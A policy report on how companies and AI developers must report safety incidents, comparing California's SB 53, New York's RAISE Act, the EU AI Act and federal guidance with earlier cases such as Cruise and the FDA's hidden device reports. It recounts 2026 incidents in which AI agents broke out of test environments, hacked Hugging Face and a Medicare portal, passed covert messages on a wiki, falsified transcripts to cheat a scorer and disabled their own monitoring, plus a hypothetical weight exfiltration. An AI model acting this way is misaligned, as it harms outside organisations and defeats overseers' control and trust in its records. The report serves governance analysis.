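Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, under an agreement with federal prosecutors to defer the case. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits hurt the company far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

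If Cruise's narrative had been published in full, a witness, a paramedic or the injured woman's lawyer could have compared it with what they knew and noticed the omission. When a narrative is secret, only the regulator can notice that it is incomplete, and Cruise had misled the regulator too.

### Millions of device reports that doctors could not see

Regulators can also keep mandatory reports out of public view without any company claiming a trade secret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each event. These "alternative summary reports" went into an internal database. The arrangement saved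 work for companies and the FDA, but many doctors did not know it existed.

KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, exposed the practice in March 2019. It found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. The public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while manufacturers had reported nearly 10,000 more malfunctions through summaries. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled.

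The FDA ended the programme that year and released about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. It still accepts summaries of some malfunctions but now publishes them in MAUDE. This saves most of the paperwork and lets readers see how many events each summary covers, so the FDA could have reduced paperwork without keeping the reports secret.

### What AI developers may redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of frontier AI models publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents only as necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and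 keep the full text for five years. (Incident reports go to the state under separate provisions, which exempt them from public records requests.)

Suppose a developer's framework sets a test score above which it would not release a model, and the developer hides that score. It would have to disclose that it had removed a threshold and give a reason, such as preventing attackers from learning what its safeguards can withstand. Readers could then ask why publishing the score would be dangerous, or whether another developer publishes its own. The public has nothing comparable to challenge in Tesla's redacted narratives.

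But SB 53 has no equivalent of NHTSA's chief counsel. The developer decides what to remove, and the redaction rule doesn't require it to send the state a full copy. The attorney general could presumably obtain one in an investigation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break it by making cuts that leave the remaining text deceptive, but someone would first have to suspect that the cuts had done this.

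The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, dealt with this problem. It allowed similar redactions in the published safety protocol, but gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments modelled on California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

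Article 78 of the EU AI Act mainly restricts the authorities that receive information rather than the developers that publish it. Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and ongoing investigations. They may demand only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information and issue warnings. Article 78 covers material that the public would not have received anyway, so the developer doesn't have to tell the public what remains secret or why.

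The European approach gives regulators the best access, while California's gives the public the best explanation of what was redacted. A law could do both by requiring developers to send regulators the full text and publish a redacted version with reasons for the redactions.

### When secrecy is justified

Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold an account of a crash on a public road. Waymo and Zoox, which compete with Tesla, publish their crash narratives, and none of the 17 narratives released from Tesla seems to reveal how its software works. There is a stronger case for withholding software versions, because a rival could use them to follow a company's progress. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but wants a strong presumption that the facts of a crash are public.

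Security is a much better reason for withholding details, particularly for AI. A precise account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same until the developer fixes the weakness. This is a reason to set an expiry date on confidentiality. Under NHTSA's rules, companies already state how long they want protection, but they can request it indefinitely.

Privacy justifies masking names and exact locations, as Waymo does, but seldom justifies hiding the whole narrative. Privacy is also hard to guarantee. Electrek identified some of the dead using reports in which Tesla had hidden nearly everything of interest, so the redactions protected the company more than the victims.

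Limiting confidentiality claims to a few fields helps less if those fields contain the explanation of what happened. Requiring companies to justify their claims in writing helps only if someone checks the reasons, and NHTSA's chief counsel would have thousands of Tesla narratives to review. An independent reviewer could read a random sample and publish the share of claims that were justified, without revealing any secrets. A stricter rule would make the text public unless the agency upheld the claim by a deadline. Companies would no longer benefit from delay, but an overworked agency might release details of a real security weakness because nobody had read the file in time. Automatic release is therefore safer for crash narratives than for descriptions of how to defeat an AI system's safeguards.

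## What must AI developers report today, and who may see it?

As of December 2026, the EU and California require AI developers to report certain kinds of serious harm, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. No US federal law imposes a general duty to report. The reports that AI laws require go to officials, who don't have to publish them. Developers often don't have to tell anyone about a dangerous failure that hurt nobody.

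| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets; a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Nothing automatically |
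| EU AI Act, Article 73 (probably no effect before December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | The authority in the country where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, whichever authority is appropriate | Exempt from public records requests | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
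| Federal guidance | Control incident or near miss | None, because it is voluntary | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No legal immunity | Whatever the company chooses |
| Federal securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors | Four business days | Investors | None | The company's filing |

### The EU's duty for the most powerful models

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 computing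 operations.

A serious incident, under Article 3 of the Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to one of several listed harms. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting those that involve general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice does. It is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and its deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved:

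- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Some of these harms are not physical. For example, unlawful discrimination by an AI recruitment tool could count as a breach of fundamental rights. In every case, the harm must already have happened.

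The code also commits its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy). The Act's definition does not mention these breaches, and Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that it arguably excludes a hack that causes none of the listed harms. Such breaches do count under the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines aren't binding. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it need not report a stolen model at all.

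The first report covers what the company knows about the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the response, plus any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company has noticed, which can include data on near misses. This data is useful, but the AI Office gets it only from companies that have also had a serious incident.

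In its template for these reports, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that this may not hold in practice. Even if it does, it protects companies much less than European aviation law, which limits what authorities may do with a report. No comparable rule stops the AI Office from opening a case because of what a company told it.

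Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The size of the fine gives companies a good reason to report clear cases. It is less effective when a company is unsure whether an event is reportable, because reporting may prompt an investigation and staying silent may be an offence.

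### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety components of products such as lifts. It uses the same definition of a serious incident, but the reports go to the national authority where the incident happened instead of the AI Office. Its deadlines are binding. The provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the cause.

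Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

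Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, on monitoring systems after their release, so the postponement may not formally cover it. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply until the later dates. The postponed rules apparently include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so companies probably have no duty under Article 73 before December 2027.

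The delay doesn't affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The provider of a chatbot's underlying model must now tell the AI Office if the model contributes to a death. The provider of a specialised hiring system probably doesn't yet have to tell anyone under the AI Act if the system unlawfully rejects thousands of applicants.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

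SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
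3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

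Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It also requires the most judgement, because the developer has to decide whether its model's deception reveals a higher risk of catastrophe. The Vanderbilt case showed the weakness of relying on an organisation to judge itself, since the hospital had to decide whether its own error counted as neglect.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

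Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

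The summary may contain very little. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the AI agent breakouts so far has clearly met California's definition. If a year had only one incident, the office would struggle to describe it without revealing which of a handful of developers was responsible, so it might have to leave out most of what other companies could learn from.

SB 53 has another confidential channel, which may prove more informative. Every three months by default, large developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public records exemption also covers these summaries. A developer could describe a near miss in one, but the law doesn't specifically require it.

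The exemption prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, can still see them. SB 53 has no equivalent of the waiver that American pilots can get by reporting to NASA, so a developer gets no leniency for reporting promptly.

California meant the law to produce evidence about AI risks that could inform later policies, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident works against that aim because it excludes most less serious events.

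### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Because their definition of such an incident is essentially the same as California's, they will mostly make companies report the same rare events sooner.

New York's legislature passed a much broader law in 2025 than the one the state ended up with. The legislature's version also covered events that had harmed nobody, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These events included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the escape of its weights and the failure of important controls. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the definition of a reportable event into line with California's.

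Under the original wording, developers could have argued at length about what counted as demonstrable evidence, but they would have had to report many dangerous failures before someone died. The final version mostly does not require this.

The shorter deadline is still an improvement, because a state that learns of a loss of control after three days has a better chance of warning other potential victims than one that learns after two weeks. But it helps only once the company has noticed the problem. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that takes two months to notice what its agent did can still report on time.

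### What Washington asks for

US law has no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Several older laws cover particular consequences. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, and some federal laws do the same in industries such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety.

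Public companies must also tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to them. This will matter more to AI developers as they go public, as Anthropic filed to do in October. But the rule covers attacks that endanger a company's own systems or data, so if a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim is more likely than the developer to have to report it.

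In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, the national signals intelligence agency; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance addresses the difference between an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, and what the agencies call a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble.

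The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the agent's task or preserve human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker plants hidden instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

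A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company, so the definition is much broader than California's. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody has therefore caused a control incident under this guidance, though people in aviation or medicine might call the same event a near miss.

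When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside what the user intended. A company that relied on the announcement might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring without affecting anything else, although the guidance would cover that incident.

Three of the guidance's ten practices concern reporting. They ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Earlier practices ask companies to prepare by defining the severity of incidents and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report problems. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance also provides for companies to share information about incidents and near misses with the three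 agencies.

After Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

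No statute backs the task force's demand that companies report incidents "immediately." Companies that want government contracts or fear export controls may well comply anyway, but the demand does not define what counts as an incident, how soon "immediately" is, or what officials may do with a report. Michael's process could settle some of these questions. The agencies' work is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

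No general reporting duty had become law by the end of November, but Congress could create one. In September, Merken and Scarcella described a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it caused harm. Another proposal, in the Senate, would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions.

A federal system could also reduce what the states learn. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, or even a federal guidance document, in place of its own reporting rule, and those federal requirements do not have to include sending reports to the state.

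### A stolen copy that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer based in California leaves an agent running overnight in a test. The agent finds an open network connection and copies the model's weights to a rented server outside the company. In the morning, engineers find the copy and delete it, and nobody is harmed.

The developer almost certainly doesn't have to report the event to California. The first and third kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury, and the second requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth might apply if the agent had deceived the engineers to get the copy out, but it used a connection they had left open. The answer would probably be the same in New York and Illinois in 2027. If the developer had signed the EU's code and sold the model in Europe, it would have to report the event to the AI Office within five days. The event clearly fits the federal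 definition of a control incident, but the developer could choose not to report it.

Suppose that nobody notices the copy, and it disables a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The developer would have 15 days to report to California, or 24 hours if other people were still in danger. From January, it would have 72 hours under the newer state laws. Under the EU's code it would still have five days, because the theft of the weights and the attack on the hospital are serious cybersecurity breaches. It would have two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The engineers could have prevented this death if another developer had warned them about the same open connection a month earlier, but most of these rules didn't require that warning.

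The gap has already affected a real case. OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, and California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation even after a company reports an incident.

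High thresholds can reasonably be defended because agents break small rules constantly, and an emergency office with a few AI specialists could not study every attempt to open a forbidden file. The Institute of Medicine kept its list of compulsory reports short for the same reason, but it paired that list with protected voluntary reporting of everything else. The AI laws have mostly adopted only the short compulsory list.

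### Where could a developer report a near miss?

If the company's firewall had blocked the agent before it copied anything, the event would be a near miss even under the federal definition. The developer could report it to NIST, the NSA and CISA, but it would be giving the government an account of what had failed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such an account could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Voluntary guidance can't give a company immunity from a lawsuit or stop a court from ordering it to produce its records.

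Information about cyberattacks has stronger protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share details of threats. The law might cover the technical details of a weakness that an AI agent exploited, but it was not written for agents that misbehave without an attacker. Its future is also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress in November to renew it for another 10 years.

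A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies goes further by both requiring reports and protecting them. Companies will have 72 hours to report a major incident to CISA. The law exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, prevents courts from admitting them as evidence and limits regulators' use of them for enforcement. It might apply to some AI developers, but the duty to report hasn't started because it depends on a rule that isn't yet in effect. That rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

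Employees have somewhat better protection than their companies, at least for the most serious concerns. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally. In the EU, the AI Office accepts anonymous tips, and the whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

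These channels are for people who think their employer is doing something dangerous or illegal. An engineer who left a network connection open, noticed in time and wants other laboratories to check theirs has no such accusation to make. A pilot who made a similar mistake could report it to NASA, which would remove the pilot's name and warn the airlines. Neither the AI laws in force in the EU and California nor the federal guidance sets up an equivalent system.

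## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. The public learned of these incidents mostly because the developers chose to disclose them, or because a victim, researcher or journalist reported them first. The reporting laws in California and the EU contributed little to the public finding out.

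| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or authority heard | Public heard | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July, after early signs in late May | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | By 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers, though OpenAI may have known first |
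| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | About August | September | By 23 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's model submits visa forms | May and August | By October | By October | October | Apparently Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | During an outside lab's test | Nearly two months before the public | Unclear | By the end of November | Unclear |

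### Where the time went

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

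Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and by the next day it had told Hugging Face and the public. That is quick for a company that has just discovered it is responsible for something like a crime, and much quicker than California's law would have required.

It looks slower when measured from the first warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board that agents were using to communicate without permission. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the problems it could see and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. As at Bristol and Chester, the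 warning had got only partway up the organisation. OpenAI now thinks some of the early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

The German case began earlier but became public later. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been using the site to pass messages to one another. The researchers pieced together deleted pages from its edit history.

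OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already published. But its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Next Web also writes that outsiders found the activity and OpenAI's monitoring did not. Both accounts could be true if an outsider alerted OpenAI's leaders before the report came out.

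Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach after discovering it, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). European aviation law avoids such a delay by setting a deadline measured in hours for the first notice and a later deadline for the analysis.

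Anthropic's two cases were odder and less harmful. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. In July, another test led a model to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the police complained that it took roughly two months for the incident to be detected and reported.

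Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident, so even a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have made little difference. Deadlines would have helped much more in the Medicare, wiki and Gemini cases, where the developer had the facts for weeks without reporting them. To shorten both kinds of delay, a law has to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

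### Below California's threshold

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. This is unsurprising given the law's wording, because the agents hurt nobody and caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

The best argument for a report rests on the law's category for models that deceive their developer, which requires no injury. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify the records of their own work, but they were trying to deceive an automated scorer. The deception would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably have decided either way on whether it did, although someone who had just watched hundreds of agents break into another company might think so.

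OpenAI itself seems to have found the result unsatisfactory. The company opposed the law before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The attack fell below the reporting threshold, but OpenAI still faced a lawsuit over it. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegations have not yet been proved.

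After this suit, a lawyer advising another developer might well recommend a shorter incident report. OpenAI admitted in its published account that staff saw warning signs in late May, and anyone trying to show that the July breach was foreseeable would want to quote that admission. OpenAI had no duty to California to publish it and received no protection for doing so. This doesn't make the lawsuit wrong, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but the same conflict between learning and accountability led the Institute of Medicine to propose two reporting systems.

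### What the EU was owed

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to. OpenAI arguably did not have to under Fischer and Presta's reading of the AI Act. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The duty may also not cover every model involved. The Next Web points out that it applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the breach. But agents running another model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, also copied private data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the research model's unreleased status would not exempt the whole incident.

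*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports another, broader objection from lawyers, who say the Act's exemption for research puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking reply that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover much of the danger in the table above. Models can endanger others before they go on sale, as the one that attacked Hugging Face's servers did, and the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Gemini incidents all happened during testing.

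OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during testing, voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches in the two hacking cases had affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

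By its own account in early December, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. News organisations have called this an investigation, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open in December or January.

The wiki case shows how little outsiders can check even when a company reports an incident. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He later declined to say when it had arrived. Outsiders would need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", assuming the wiki counted as a serious incident. Publishing the date would reveal no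 trade secrets and wouldn't help an attacker.

### OpenAI writes its own rules

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers unexpected or concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models, whether or not anyone is harmed. It is much broader than SB 53, and broader in some respects than the federal definition of a control incident, because a model that hides its mistakes can qualify even if it has not escaped containment.

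Any employee may flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure should be public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation should be public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, with no fixed target. These will generally be complex cases that involve third parties.

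OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay details for legal or security reasons. Employees who want to disclose an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The company says it leans towards disclosure when it isn't sure how significant an incident is.

Its first six reports explain what a model did, and some identify the model or the stage of development and count the occurrences. One describes an unreleased model that, when writing summaries for itself, added instructions to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another describes models that tried to conceal their mistakes and invented missing historical data during training. In a third, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Near-miss reports are meant to help others learn, and someone building a rival model could learn something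 from each of these.

The deadlines are weaker than they look. They don't limit how long OpenAI takes to notice a problem, and the earliest incident in the first batch dated from the previous October. More seriously, they don't apply to cases involving third parties. The public might hear within six business days that an agent wrote misleading notes to itself, but OpenAI would have no target for disclosing that an agent broke into a government website. Some of those cases are hard to investigate, and announcing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it could cause further harm. But neither reason justifies making the victim wait, and a separate deadline for telling victims would place little burden on OpenAI.

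The other weakness is that OpenAI alone decides which cases to publish. An employee who disagrees can appeal only to other people at OpenAI, and readers can't see what the company left out. OpenAI knew about the wiki before outsiders exposed it, but had decided it was too similar to earlier examples to need its own disclosure. Under the new procedure, the same people could make the same judgement. However, the company describes the framework as a step towards shared standards, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

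OpenAI has at least used the procedure. It had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That makes about 21 cases in five weeks, but nobody outside the company knows how many it considered.

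### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has long reported many of its incidents in system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue based on public documents from before the summer's break-ins, lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 involved one model, Mythos Preview.

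A company, like a hospital, will have a longer list of incidents if it looks harder and publishes more, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models behaved worse. The catalogue warns that many descriptions were too thin to grade confidently, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or withheld. It also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. Two cases are little evidence, but they suggest that developers will tell a trusted outsider some things that they won't publish under their own names.

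Companies publish system cards when they release models, which may be long after an incident. Anthropic has also announced incidents separately. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI named itself in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). It also published a detailed report on those breaches. In October it disclosed the visa forms and the police tip, along with several other unintended actions. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose which cases to disclose, but of the two only OpenAI has published targets for how quickly to disclose them.

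Google's record in the Gemini case is the weakest of the three. Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies much sooner. If it did, they had the information they needed, and the public silence mainly hurt other developers whose test environments might have had the same weakness. One case is not enough to judge how Google usually behaves, but the public might not have learned of this one if the newspaper had not asked.

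### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

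Wijk and colleagues studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI stressed in its own account that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded more specifically that the agents seemed to want to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks, and some joined the attack after recognising that it had nothing to do with their assignment.

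The finding with the most direct consequences for incident reporting is that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. A pilot can lie in a report, but investigators can check it against the flight recorder. If AI agents can alter the record itself, a developer might file an honest report that is wrong, so developers need logs that the agents can't access.

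OpenAI deserves credit for widening the researchers' access. The researchers had planned to spend two days there, but after their early drafts described gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

OpenAI still controlled what the researchers could investigate. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

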